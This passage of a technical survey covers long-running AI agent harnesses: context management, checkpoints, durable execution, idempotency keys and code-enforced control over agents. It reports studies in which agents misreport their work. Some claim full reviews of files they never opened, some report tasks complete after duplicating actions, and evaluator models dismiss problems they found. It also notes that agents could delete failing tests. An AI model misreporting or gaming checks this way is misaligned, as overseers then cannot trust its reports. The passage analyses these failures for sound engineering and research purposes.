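| Elision | 37.1% | 39.6% | $1.23 | $1.64 |
| Elision with recall | 35.7% | 40.7% | $1.26 | $1.65 |
| Summaries | 37.9% | 39.3% | $0.87 | $1.58 |
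| Staged | 37.2% | 40.9% | $0.84 | $1.37 |

Managing the context helped most when the window was small. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised success by an average of 35.7 percentage points at 32,000 tokens but only 2.7 at 128,000. On Terminal-Bench, the gain fell from 9.5 points to 2.8. The main reason is that, without management, 78.7% of the SWE-bench runs ran out of space with the smallest window, compared with 8.7% with the largest. Many of the runs with the smallest window ran out while the agent was still looking for the code it had to change.

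The managed agents lasted longer but otherwise worked in much the same way. There is little sign that a very short context improved their performance, since every strategy did slightly worse with 32,000 tokens than with 128,000. This result doesn't rule out harm from noise in the context, because the harness removed nothing until the window was fairly full.

At every window size, the staged strategy was on average the cheapest way to manage the context, and it succeeded about as often as the others. Removing tool results often freed enough space to avoid an expensive summary. However, for the largest Nemotron on SWE-bench Verified with a 32,000-token window, summaries alone cost $1.25 per task and succeeded 58.4% of the time, compared with $1.45 and 55.6% for the staged strategy.

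Letting models recall removed results made almost no difference. Elision with recall beat plain elision in 15 of 32 comparisons, lost in 14 and tied in three, and its average success was 0.36 points lower. In 36 of the 64 settings with a recall tool, the models never used it. The smallest Nemotron used it most, making over four recalls per task on Terminal-Bench at 32,000 tokens, and scored 3.4 points lower than with plain elision.

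This is a serious objection to the idea that a full log makes up for lossy summaries. But each run had at most 300 steps, and the agent could usually recover information by rereading a file. A log should matter more when the agent needs the reason for a decision it made hundreds of calls ago and no file records that reason. The study didn't test that case. It also ran each task only once per setting, and with 89 tasks, many of the differences on Terminal-Bench could be due to chance.

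The agent's plan was another form of external memory. The model updated it with a tool, and the harness added the current version to every call. For the smallest Nemotron, a plan raised the success rate by 11.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.5 on Terminal-Bench. Without a plan, 68.6% of its SWE-bench runs ended before it had edited anything, compared with 27.8% with one. The largest Nemotron and Mistral scored 2.0 and 0.4 points lower on SWE-bench with a plan, but their costs fell by about 30%, mostly because they spent less time checking finished work.

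The effect of the tools also varied. The full set included a command line and special tools for reading, searching and editing files. Without the special tools, the smallest Nemotron lost 15 points on SWE-bench. The largest scored 3.6 points higher with just the command line, at less than half the cost. Mistral lost 23.2 points on SWE-bench without the special tools but gained 6.7 on Terminal-Bench, where it already did most of its work through the command line.

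## Checkpoints and recovery after a failure

To recover from a crash, a run needs a checkpoint, which is a saved record of its state. If the computer restarts at call 400 of the migration, the model's notes are still on disk, but software has to start the program again and continue from the right step. The program that runs the model uses the checkpoint to do this, whereas memory is information for the model itself. A handoff file can partly serve both purposes, but only if the model reads it and interprets it correctly.

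Abnormal's *Agent Reliability Is a Distributed Systems Problem* describes an agent that investigated possible email threats without checkpoints. The company's message queue treated each investigation as one indivisible job, so if a run failed after several steps, the next attempt started from the beginning. Abnormal considered this reasonable while investigations were short, but they grew to include far more calls to other services.

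If each call in the migration had a 0.1% chance of a crash or network failure, most 800-call runs would be interrupted at least once. Repeating the first 400 calls with the full history would cost about $85 for input, even at Opus 4.6's prices for cached text.

An agent has to save its state before a long wait, just as it does to recover from a crash. Cloudflare removes an idle agent from working memory after roughly 70 to 140 seconds and wakes it when a request, an email or a scheduled alarm arrives. An agent that expects a delivery in three weeks therefore has to store what it is waiting for and when to treat it as late.

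The chat history is a poor place to store an agent's state. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context*, a Google tutorial, warn that a model that resumes after three days with a long history often "remembers" approvals that nobody gave. They give no figures, but their advice to store the state explicitly, apart from the conversation, is sensible. If only the manager's reply can set a stored approval field, the program can check that field without querying the model.

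### Snapshots and event logs

A snapshot records an agent's state at one moment. For an agent that orders parts, it might contain the chosen supplier, the price and the fact that the agent is waiting for approval. After a crash, the program loads the latest snapshot and continues from there. Cloudflare's example agent saves one snapshot after gathering what it needs for a task and another after a subagent returns its result. A crash between these points loses only the subagent's work.

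With an event log, the software adds each event to the end and never changes earlier entries. To restore the state, it applies the events in order from the beginning. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent harness that works this way and also reconstructs the model's context from the log.

A snapshot is smaller and quicker to load than an event log, but a log shows how the state came about and lets the system return to any earlier point. Systems can also combine the two by loading a snapshot and applying only the events logged after it.

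Saved state can be misleading after a crash because a job marked "in progress" may belong to a process that no longer exists. *AgentR* (Samanta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for literature reviews that stores each stage in a database and looks for these orphaned jobs. Its model calls completed 99.2% of their jobs, but this is weak evidence about recovery because the prototype only partly implements the method for rebuilding a lost job queue.

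### Durable execution step by step

Durable execution applies the event log to an ordinary program. Thoughtworks' *Durable computing* traces the idea to Jim Gray's work on database transactions in the 1970s. Several of today's tools grew out of internal systems at large companies, including Temporal, which originated at Uber, and Conductor, which Netflix developed. According to *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026), Temporal keeps an event history and replays it, while DBOS holds the workflow's state in a database.

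The stock-ordering agent in Prakash's *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* shows why this is useful. Suppose a factory needs 500 bearings, and the computer restarts while the agent is waiting for a manager to approve the price. The log might look like this:

| Step | Recorded result |
|---|---|
| 1. Request quotes | Supplier A: $4,800; supplier B: $5,000 |
| 2. Ask the model to choose | Supplier A |
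| 3. Send the price to the manager | Message sent |
| 4. Wait for a reply | Nothing yet |
| 5. Place the order | Not started |

The runtime, the software that manages the log, restarts the program from its first line. When the program requests quotes, the runtime finds the result of step 1 and returns it without contacting the suppliers. It does the same for steps 2 and 3. The program now has the same quotes and chosen supplier as before the restart. Step 4 has no result, so the program goes back to waiting. When the manager replies, the runtime records the approval and the program moves on to the order.

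Recovery by replaying recorded results works only if the code between the steps is deterministic, meaning that the same results always lead to the same next step. If the program reads the clock directly and behaves differently after 5 p.m., a replay in the evening may take a different path. The runtime therefore has to record the time as a result too.

### Why the model's answer must be stored

A model can give a different answer to the same prompt. Suppose the manager has approved supplier A, the computer crashes, and the runtime prompts the model again, which now chooses supplier B. The program then reaches the approval step, reads the approval recorded for A, and orders from B at a price the manager never saw.

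*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) recommends recording every model output and tool response to prevent this. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that stores each response with a hash of its request. When the same request comes up during replay, the software returns the stored response instead of calling the model again. A strict mode compares the replay with the original log event by event and reports the first difference, which exposes code that reads the clock.

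*LogAct* (2026) argues that agents don't fit durable execution, which assumes a control flow defined in advance and explicit actions for undoing completed steps. The control flow objection seems less serious for a simple agent loop. The loop is fixed code, and the model's choice of the next tool is recorded like any other result, so a replay can follow a path nobody planned. The lack of undo actions is a real problem, and recording more events doesn't solve it.

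### An order sent twice

Suppose the manager approves, the agent sends the order and the supplier accepts it, but the computer crashes before the runtime can record the result. *L3M* explains that this can happen because an action in the outside world and the record of its result are two separate operations.

After the restart, the log contains the approval but no result for the order. It would look the same if the crash had happened just before the request reached the supplier. If the runtime retries the order, it follows an at-least-once rule, and the factory may receive 1,000 bearings. If it never retries, it follows an at-most-once rule, and the factory may receive none.

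An idempotency key makes the retry safe. It is an identifier that lets the supplier recognise a repeated request:

1. The runtime creates a key for this order and records it before sending anything.
2. It sends the order with the key.
3. The supplier accepts the order and stores the key with it.
4. The computer crashes before the runtime records the confirmation.
5. After the restart, the runtime sends the same order with the same key.
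6. The supplier finds the key, creates no second order and returns the original confirmation.

If the crash had happened before step 2, the supplier would have no record of the key and would accept the order normally. The runtime doesn't need to determine which case occurred.

The supplier has to support such keys and keep them long enough. tianpan.co's *Agent Idempotency* (2026) warns that a key may expire before a long workflow retries. If the supplier deletes keys after 24 hours, a workflow that crashes on Friday evening and restarts on Monday morning could still place two orders.

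### Checking before a retry

If a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, an agent can check whether its order exists before sending it again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that this can't always work. When the agent gets no reply and finds no order in the supplier's list, it can't tell whether the request is lost or only delayed. An agent that always completes the task when the request is lost must eventually send it again. If the original request arrives after that, the supplier has two orders. Waiting before the check is safe only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

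Li, who works at Microsoft, tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services for tasks such as billing, email and software deployment. The software deliberately introduced faults. The table shows how often the six strongest models repeated an action.

| Fault | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The request was delayed and arrived later | 56% |
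| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The models handled lost replies well because they usually checked before trying again. In the other two cases, checking couldn't help. Li also gave four of the models services that accepted a key for every action that needed one. These models attached keys in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

Waiting before checking was a good substitute for keys only when the delay was short and predictable. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes led to exactly one action in 99% of runs. When the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait led to exactly one action in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. With keys, which the harness attached automatically, 94% of runs had exactly one action, and the average run took 1.5 minutes.

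Models repeated fewer actions when a service gave them no way to check whether an action had already gone through. They usually asked a human operator in that case, whereas a list of recent actions made them overconfident. In 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete.

These percentages come from faults that Li introduced on purpose, so they don't show how often real agents duplicate actions. The instructions also included a sentence telling the models to do everything exactly once. Without it, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve.

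### Who creates the key

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studies failures that occurred naturally in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. A block of code might add a product to a shopping cart, create an address and then fail. The agent sees the error, rewrites the block and reruns it, even though the first two actions have already taken effect.

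The researchers examined 143 such cases and found that the agent's recovery did harm in 30. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimated a rate of about 25%, with a range of 16% to 34%. In two thirds of the harmful cases, the agent repeated an action. In the others, it deleted something or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, which no idempotency key would prevent. Most cases came from older models and one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, so the rate may be lower for current leading models.

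In a pilot with 17 of these cases, gpt-oss-20b had to supply an identifier for each operation. This didn't detectably reduce the harm, because the model gave the same operation a new identifier when it retried. Stronger models rarely did this in Li's experiments, but Li still suggests that the harness assign each intended action one fixed identifier. Durable execution makes this easy, since the program reaches the same step on every replay and the runtime can build the identifier from the run's number and the step's position.

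A harness could instead derive the key from the content of the request. Trofimov and Novikov calculate that this would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, but it would also have matched actions that the task required in 30 runs. For example, if the stock-ordering agent needed another 500 bearings a month later, the supplier would treat the new order as a repeat.

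### One approval, several orders

Developers usually get checkpointing from a framework, and "resume" means different things in different frameworks. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested specific versions of five agent frameworks, using fixed scripts instead of a live model. LangGraph, a graph-based workflow tool, didn't repeat completed work after a pause for approval but could repeat it after a crash. According to its documentation, CrewAI skips completed work when it restores a run, but it repeated some completed steps in the tests. LlamaIndex states that steps in its Workflows can run again and tells developers to make sure repeating them is safe.

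Khan also sent the same approval to several processes at once. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the approved action. If two servers receive the manager's approval for the bearings at once, each may place an order. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in shared storage before it acts, so only one can proceed. Khan doesn't estimate how often such duplicate actions happen in practice.

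### Separating the log, the harness and the sandbox

Anthropic originally ran each agent of its hosted service in a single container, an isolated environment that held the event log, the harness and the files the agent was working on. If the container failed, the whole session was lost. Engineers also struggled to find the cause of a stuck session, because a bug in the harness and a failed container looked the same from outside. They often could not open the container to investigate, because it could hold user data.

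In April 2026, Anthropic described a new design that separates the session log, the harness and the sandbox, where the agent runs code and edits files. If the harness crashes, a new one needs only the session's identifier to fetch the log and continue. In a simple loop, the last event in the log is usually enough to determine the next step. If that event is a tool result, for example, the harness calls the model.

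When a sandbox fails, the harness reports the failure to the model as a tool error. If the model retries, the service sets up a new sandbox from a standard recipe. This can restore the starting environment, but not edits that existed only in the old sandbox. The migration agent should therefore save each finished module to a Git repository outside the sandbox.

The separation also made sessions start faster. Previously, every session had to wait for its container, even if it never used one. Now the model can begin as soon as the harness has read the log, and the service creates a container only when the agent needs it. Anthropic reports that the median delay before the first token fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile delay by over 90%, but gives no figures for how reliably sessions recover. A new harness may also find that the log ends with a request for an outside action and no result,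 as in the bearings example.

### What recovery leaves unsolved

A replay restores recorded results, including any that are out of date. Suppose supplier A quotes $4,800 on Monday and raises the price on Tuesday, and the manager approves Monday's price on Wednesday. After a restart, the runtime correctly returns the old quote. The program therefore needs a separate step that checks the current price just before ordering and asks the manager again if it has risen. Prakash also mentions suppliers who ask a question or never answer, and the agent needs to handle those cases even if nothing crashes.

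Developers may also change the program while a task is running. Suppose they add a credit check before the order while the agent is waiting for the bearings. After a restart, the new program reaches the credit check, but the next result in the log is the order confirmation. The runtime should stop with an error; otherwise, it might return the confirmation as the result of the credit check. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists unchanged code and configuration among the conditions for a faithful replay, along with a check that each recorded result belongs to the current request.

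One solution is to let running tasks finish on the old version, but the company then has to keep that version available for weeks, and those tasks don't get the new version's bug fixes. Snapshots avoid the replay, but new code may need information that an old snapshot doesn't contain. Khan found that LangGraph could save state in an invalid format without reporting an error, while another framework, AutoGen AgentChat, rejected altered state.

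Some actions can't be undone. The agent may be able to cancel a second order, perhaps for a fee, but it can't unsend an email. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, since the customer still paid twice in the meantime. Letting the model clean up freely is also risky. In three of the recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov examined, the agent emptied a shopping cart that had existed before the run. It is safer to delay an action until the steps around it have succeeded, for instance by preparing a draft order, but not every service allows this.

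A checkpoint can also preserve a mistake. If the model misread supplier A's quote as covering 500 bearings instead of 50, every replay returns the choice based on that misreading. Storing the model's answer keeps the run consistent, but it also means the model doesn't reread the quote after a restart. In the vending machine simulation, restoring a checkpoint taken after Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared its business closed would have kept that declaration in the history.

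An event log makes it possible to return to a point before a mistake, if somebody finds the mistake. *Tracking State Footprints* proposes, as future research, giving a fresh agent a record of what the failed one did and which of its actions took effect, so that it can work out how to continue. The hardest part is deciding what to do about actions outside the system. For example, returning to step 1 lets the model reread the quote, but it doesn't cancel an order that the supplier has already accepted.

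## Ways of placing control outside the model

After a crash, durable execution replays the steps a program has already taken. The runtime does this the same way whether a programmer fixed the steps in advance or the model chose them one at a time. For the company with 200 modules to migrate, who chooses the steps determines whether the agent can start module 74 before module 73 passes its tests.

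### Requested and imposed structure

Suppose the company instructs the agent in the prompt to test each module before starting the next. A good model will probably follow the instruction most of the time, but it is only text in the context. If the model calls a tool to open module 74 before running the tests for module 73, the harness still opens the file.

Externally imposed structure means control flow, checks or permissions fixed in code or data that the model cannot change during the run. In the migration, the harness could run the tests itself and provide module 74 only after module 73 passes. A step is requested rather than imposed if the model can move on just by claiming to have done it.

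If the agent can edit the list of finished modules or the tests, it can change the result of any check that relies on them, so putting a rule in a file is not enough to impose it on the agent.

Midway through a project, a team at Salesforce began using the harness to enforce a rule that had previously been only a written instruction. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spent ten days reproducing a published machine learning result. Its main session, the driver, gave tasks to other model sessions called workers. A worker watching a running job had to stay active until the job ended, or the computer could stand idle until the driver next woke up. The first time a worker stopped too early, the rule went into every worker's instructions. When it happened again, the harness gained a guard that prevents a worker from ending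 its session while its job is still running, even if the worker reports that it has finished. The failure didn't recur, though two incidents are too few to show how often workers ignored the written rule.

### Anthropic's November 2025 harness

Most of the structure in the harness that Anthropic used to build a copy of claude.ai consists of requests to the model. The first session, run by what Anthropic calls the initializer agent, has its own prompt, with instructions to create the feature list, the progress log and a start-up script, and to save a first version of the project in Git.

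Each entry in the feature list describes something a user should be able to do. One entry is that the "New Chat" button should create a fresh conversation, with five steps for checking this, from opening the main page to finding the conversation in the sidebar. The last field records whether the feature passes and starts as false.

Later sessions use a different prompt, with instructions to work on one feature, test it, record the result and commit the code (save a new version in Git).

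Code starts the sessions and supplies the appropriate prompt. The model chooses the feature, tests it and changes its field to true to mark it as passing. If a session marked five features as passing without opening the application, it would violate its instructions, but the loop by itself would still start the next session.

The list is still useful because a person can repeat the five steps and check whether the entry is true. It would also be easy to turn the request into a gate by having a separate program carry out the steps in a browser and update the field, and letting the model read the list but not edit it.

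### Code that chooses the next step

A fixed pipeline is the simplest way to keep the model from choosing the next step. The program calls the model, stores the reply, inserts the relevant part into the next prompt and continues in the order its author wrote down. The model can do a step badly, but it can't skip or postpone one.

Larson's *Building an internal agent* describes a system in which either a model or a script can coordinate the same tools. At his company, Imprint, engineers posted links to proposed code changes in a Slack channel, but often nobody marked the ones already merged into the main code. Larson asked a model to read the last ten messages, look up the linked changes on GitHub and mark the merged ones with an emoji. This worked well, except that the model sometimes marked changes that were still waiting for review, and then nobody looked at them.

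Larson therefore added a setting to the system. With `coordinator: llm`, the model requests tools in a loop, while with `coordinator: script`, a Python program calls them. The script can use the same tools and data, and can call a model as a subagent if a step needs judgement. The emoji task needs no judgement because GitHub already records whether a change is merged.

Larson still starts every workflow with the model in control and writes a script only if the model proves too unreliable or slow. Claude Code can almost always convert the prompt into a script on the first attempt. He gives no error rates for either version. Even when the model is in control, his software imposes some structure by supplying a list of approved tools and stopping excessive tool use.

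A pipeline has trouble with work that may have to go back a step. A state machine handles this by listing the possible steps and the conditions for moving between them. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build one in LangGraph. The program keeps a record with named fields, called typed state. Each node of the graph is a small function that reads this record, does one step and updates the record. After some nodes, a routing function reads the record and returns a label, such as "retry", which the graph matches to the next node.

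In one of their examples, a user asks for total revenue by region, and the model writes a database query. The program checks the query before running it and chooses the next step as follows:

```
after checking the query:
    no error                  -> run the query
    error, attempts left      -> write the query again
    error, no attempts left   -> stop and report failure
```

If the check finds an error in the first query, the program saves the error message and raises the attempt count. The model then writes a new query from a prompt that includes the message. A similar rule applies if the query passes the check but fails when it runs. The model can't report a result without running a query, and the number of attempts is limited.

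Developers can test these routes without calling a model. For example, they can create a record with an error and one attempt left, then check that the function returns "retry". If the retry rule were in a prompt instead, they would have to run the model many times and count how often it retried.

Another example program answers questions from retrieved documents. Pearson and colleagues store a grade for the evidence, instead of following the common approach of telling the model to answer only if the documents support the answer. If the grade is weak, the program searches again, or ends the run as a failure if no attempts remain. The same method can pause a run for human review. For example, when somebody asks whether the company can dismiss an employee immediately for expense fraud, the graph drafts an answer, rates the risk as high and waits for a reviewer.

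How much control this provides depends on who fills in the record. If a model rates the risk, it can avoid the review by rating a dangerous case as low risk. The model then chooses between existing branches, although it can't add a new one. The example also has a field that forces a human review whatever the risk rating, and a developer could have ordinary code set that field for every question about dismissals.

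Pearson and colleagues advise against using a graph for a single prompt, one tool call or a short sequence with no branches and no need to resume, because the record and the routing functions would only add code to maintain. Their paper is a design guide and doesn't measure whether graphs make answers more accurate. *The Loop Is the Easy Part* describes a system that extends the graph approach to the agent loop itself, declaring the loop as a state machine in data rather than writing it in code.

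### Code that decides when the work is finished

A script can also leave the model free to work in any order and only decide when it may stop:

```
until all tests pass, or 500 sessions have run:
    start a new session with the same prompt
    when it ends, run all the tests
```

Developers call this a "Ralph Wiggum" loop, after a character in The Simpsons. Anthropic mentions it among the approaches other developers use to keep an agent working through repeated cycles. In this version, the model can end a session by reporting that the migration is complete, but the script still runs the tests and starts another session if module 120 fails.

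Osmani's *Long-running Agents* claims that a script and a JSON file are enough to build a working long-running agent around such a loop in an evening. Osmani sees most of what Google and Anthropic offer as the extra work needed to make this pattern recoverable, secure and observable.

The next session may repeat a failed attempt if nobody recorded it. If one test can never pass, perhaps because it contacts a service that no longer exists, the loop keeps spending money until it reaches the limit. The agent also must not be able to change or delete the tests, because deleting a failing test is often easier than fixing the code.

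Some work has no test that a program can run. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), by Prithvi Rajasekaran, describes a gate that uses a separate model to evaluate the work. Agents asked to grade their own work tended to praise it even when a person could easily see that it was mediocre, and this was especially noticeable with visual design.

In Rajasekaran's system, the evaluator used a browser to click through the running application. It graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and the harness failed the work if any score fell below a set minimum. In one stage of building a program for making video games, the evaluator had 27 criteria to check, all for the level editor.

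A second model used as an evaluator isn't automatically strict. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, then gave reasons to dismiss them and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgements he disagreed with and changed its prompt. This took several rounds, and the evaluator still missed some bugs. But he found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a model critical of its own work.

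### A clock that wakes the agent

An outer loop starts the next session immediately. For a task with long waits, it makes more sense to start one when there may be something to do. The Salesforce architecture uses a clock for this, and one cycle, called a tick, works as follows:

1. The clock starts a new driver session.
2. The driver reads the files that describe the current state and applies any rules set in advance.
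3. It decides what to do, and either does it or gives the work to other sessions.
4. It writes the new state and the time until the next tick.
5. A hook, which is code that runs at a fixed point, lets the session end only if the state file has been written.
6. The clock waits for the chosen interval and starts again.

The model sets the interval between sessions, but code does the waiting and starts the next session. Code can also skip a scheduled session if nothing is due. If the driver stops running, a watchdog restarts it from the saved state. The watchdog stops after repeated restarts so that a broken driver doesn't restart forever.

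The hook guarantees that a state file exists, but this kind of check can't verify that the file is accurate. A driver could write "all experiments running normally" when one of them had failed. This is one reason the architecture uses separate sessions to review the work.

The architecture also has seven levels, arranged by timescale from individual tool calls, which take seconds, to the overall goal, which may take a week. Each level keeps a short file summarising the one below, so that the driver never has to read all the raw output. The driver may read at most forty lines of any log and has to delegate the rest. Unless code cuts off the log after forty lines, this limit depends on the driver to stop reading.

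Less capable models do most of the work. A session with the next most capable model reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, returns it with feedback. If the second attempt also fails, a more capable model takes over. The chain ends with a person, who in this project checked in once a day.

The clock ran for eight of the ten days and ticked 211 times, about once every 55 minutes. The driver's context was reset 47 times, and the agent asked the person for help or a decision 25 times. The agent reproduced the result it had been assigned. Nijkamp and colleagues call the run an existence proof. It had no control group, so it can't show which parts of the architecture were necessary.

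Other systems use a clock without the hierarchy. *The Agentic Runtime* describes routines, a feature that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026. A routine consists of a prompt, a code repository and a trigger, such as a schedule or a GitHub event. The trigger starts an ordinary agent session, in which the model can try another approach if it hits an unexpected error. By contrast, Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that also decide when to act.

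The designs hand different decisions to code:

| Design | What the model sees | What the system keeps | What comes next | When the work is done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 harness | Mostly the model | Mostly the model | The model, asked to take one feature at a time | The model marks features as passing |
| Fixed pipeline | Code | Code | Code | Code |
| State graph | Code selects fields from the record | Code saves the record | Routing functions | Routing functions |
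| Outer loop | The model | The model | The model | Code runs the tests |
| Separate evaluator | Mostly the models | Files written by the models | Code orders the roles, and the writing model picks the feature | Code applies minimum scores to the evaluator's grades |
| Clock and levels | The model, from short summaries | The model writes the state, and a hook requires it | The model chooses the work, and the clock starts each session | The model, with reviews and a person |

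These are typical arrangements. A node in a graph can contain an entire agent, for example, and that agent may choose what it reads.

### The migration in two versions

Under model control, the migration is an ordinary agent loop with a detailed prompt:

```
context = "Move all 200 modules to the new library.
           Take one at a time. Test it before you mark
           it as finished in modules.json."
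```

repeat:
    reply = model(context)
    if reply contains no tool request:
        stop
    result = run(reply.tool_request)
    context = context + reply + result
```

The number 200 appears only in the prompt. Nothing in the loop counts modules or checks test results.

Under script control, the same agent works on one module at a time:

```
for each module in the list of 200:
    error = none
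    repeat up to 3 times:
        run_agent(module, error)     # may edit this module only
        error = run_tests(module)    # agent cannot edit the tests
        if error is none:
            leave the inner loop
    if error is none:
        record module as "finished"
    else:
        record module as "needs a person"
```

Suppose module 73 calls module 110 to format dates. The new version of module 73 works only with the new version of module 110, but module 110 has not been updated yet and still uses the old library. The agent edits module 73 correctly, but that module's tests fail.

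In the first version, the model reads the error and can open module 110. If it handles the problem well, it migrates module 110 immediately, runs both sets of tests and continues with module 74. But it may also conclude that module 73 didn't cause the failure, mark module 73 as finished and note in its reply that it should check again later. By the time it reaches module 110, that note is almost 300,000 tokens back in the history. If the model doesn't return to it, the status file and the final report will both list module 73 as finished.

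In the second version, the agent makes three attempts and fails each time because it isn't allowed to change module 110. The script records that module 73 needs a person and moves on. Nobody mistakes the module for finished, but the script has wasted two attempts on a problem the agent couldn't solve. Module 73 would pass once module 110 is ready, but the script never goes back to it. An engineer later opens the case and finds that the tests only need to be run again.

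The programmer can fix this by making the script retry the unfinished modules until a full round completes none of them. That works for module 73, but not if modules 73 and 110 each depend on the other's new version, because neither can pass alone. The agent in the first version could edit both together. To make this possible here, the script could hand the remaining modules to an agent with wider permissions, much as Larson's scripts can call a subagent with full tool access. The script would still run the tests itself afterwards.

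### Borderline cases

Structure can be externally imposed on some model calls but not others. Suppose the first call puts the 200 modules in order of dependency, and a script then works through them in that order. The plan is imposed on the later calls, because they can't change it, but not on the call that wrote it.

An imposed plan can still be wrong. If the model leaves module 140 off the list, the script will skip it, however well the later calls work. A sensible precaution is to have code compare the plan with the folder's contents before the script starts.

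*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* tested plans that the model could revise at any time, so the plans weren't imposed on it. The results are evidence about planning, but they don't show what happens when code enforces a plan.

The Salesforce agent's experiments had written rules for stopping early. The driver, which is a model, applied them at each tick, so they were closer to instructions than to a gate. In one case, a reviewer noticed that a rule would have compared an experiment with a temporary dip in its control, and the rule was changed before the result was recorded. Code enforcing the original rule would have produced a misleading comparison.

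Orders from another model count as external control only if code prevents the model receiving them from doing anything else. In one case, after three worker sessions had failed to speed up a slow training process, the driver listed possible causes and sent new directions every thirty minutes. The time per step fell from 958 seconds to 180. The worker had to reread the directions before each action, but it received them as text, which it could have misread or ignored.

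*FlowSteer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having a model design the entire workflow. A small model called Flow-Director starts with an empty graph and makes one change at a time. It can add a planning, solving or checking step, rewrite that step's prompt, or create a branch or loop. After each change, software checks whether the graph is valid and returns feedback. When Flow-Director marks the graph as finished, a separate model carries out the steps and produces the answer.

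Flow-Director produces the graph, but the model that carries out the workflow can't rearrange it, so for that model the graph is externally imposed. Code constrains Flow-Director with a set of permitted changes, a validity check and a maximum number of turns. FlowSteer can reasonably be classified as externally structured during execution, even though no person wrote the particular workflow. Zhang and colleagues contrast it with Workflow-R1, a system developed at about the same time, in which the model calls one operation after another and may answer directly, so there is no finished graph to enforce.

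A model can also write a short program that calls several tools and returns only the useful part of the results. A talk write-up from the AI Engineer conference (2026) calls this programmatic tool calling. The program fixes the order of its own calls, but the model can write a different one on its next turn, so the program is a compact way for the model to act. Larson's scripts differ because engineers review them before the run begins, although a model may have written them too.

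A model that evaluates another model's work is external to that model, provided that code acts on the grade. In Rajasekaran's harness, the writing model couldn't get past a failed stage by insisting that it was finished. If the harness had accepted the writing model's own word that its work was good enough, the model could always have passed the check, even though code ran it.

The gate enforced minimum scores on the writing model, but the evaluator's strictness came only from a prompt asking it to grade honestly. When the evaluator dismissed problems it had found and gave a passing score, the gate let the work through, as designed.

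## Whether external structure makes long tasks more reliable

The usual case for external structure is that errors multiply over a long chain of steps, and that code can stop them from spreading. It consists of four claims:

1. An error in one step passes into the next without anyone noticing.
2. A gate after each step exposes the error while the agent can still repair it.
3. A model is a poor judge of its own work.
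4. The checks and the order of the steps should therefore lie outside the model.

### Errors that nobody reports

How often an error stays hidden depends on the task. A coding agent that runs good tests finds many of its mistakes within minutes. An agent that reviews documents gets no such signal, and the next step is usually based on its report alone.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how far such reports can be trusted. They planted defects in collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and asked agents to review the files. Every collection fitted into the models' context windows. Software then checked the agent's tool results and counted a file as opened if they contained at least one line unique to it.

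Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs with 12 models. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final report or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

The researchers designed the five tasks to demand thoroughness and refined them mainly against Claude Opus, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general. They are still good evidence that an incomplete step can look complete to whatever handles the next one. When the researchers required agents to use subagents, more runs covered every file, but 83% to 100% of the remaining incomplete reviews still had misleading reports, depending on the model.

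Comparing the list of files with the tool results takes no judgement. A harness could do it after every review and send the agent back to the files it missed.

### What a gate can achieve

If an agent gets each step of a 200-step task right 99% of the time, only about 13% of runs succeed. Suppose a gate after every step catches 90% of errors, never rejects correct work and allows one retry.

Out of 10,000 steps, the agent gets 9,900 right on the first attempt. The gate misses 10 of the 100 errors and sends the other 90 back. The agent gets 99% of those right on the second attempt, or about 89. This leaves 99.891% of steps correct, so the chance of completing all 200 steps is 0.99891^200, or about 80%.

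Further retries hardly help. With unlimited retries, every error that the gate catches eventually gets fixed, but the one in ten that it misses remains. The success rate per step is then 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.001), or 99.899%, which gives about 82% for the whole chain. If accuracy per attempt stays at 99%, exceeding this limit requires a gate that misses fewer errors.

The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. An agent that failed a step because it misunderstood the new library will often fail again. If only half the retries succeed, the chance of completing the chain with one retry per step falls from 80% to 33%.

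Real gates also reject good work. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) measured how often this happens in simulated customer service for a shop, where agents change orders and handle returns. After the agent finished, the same model, in a separate call, read up to eight recent messages and accepted or rejected the result without access to the shop's database. This verifier rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%), and cost less than one cent per task.

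The verifier is useful when most results are wrong, since it rejected five bad results for every good one. It is much less useful when 99% of the work is correct. At the same rates, in 1,000 steps it would catch 6 of the 10 errors but also reject 168 of the 990 correct steps.

| Gate after each of 200 steps | Success with one retry | Success with unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 13% |
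| Catches 50% of errors | 36% | 37% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 80% | 82% |
| Catches 99% of errors | 96% | 98% |
| Catches 61% of errors, rejects 17% of correct work | 0.1% | 39% |

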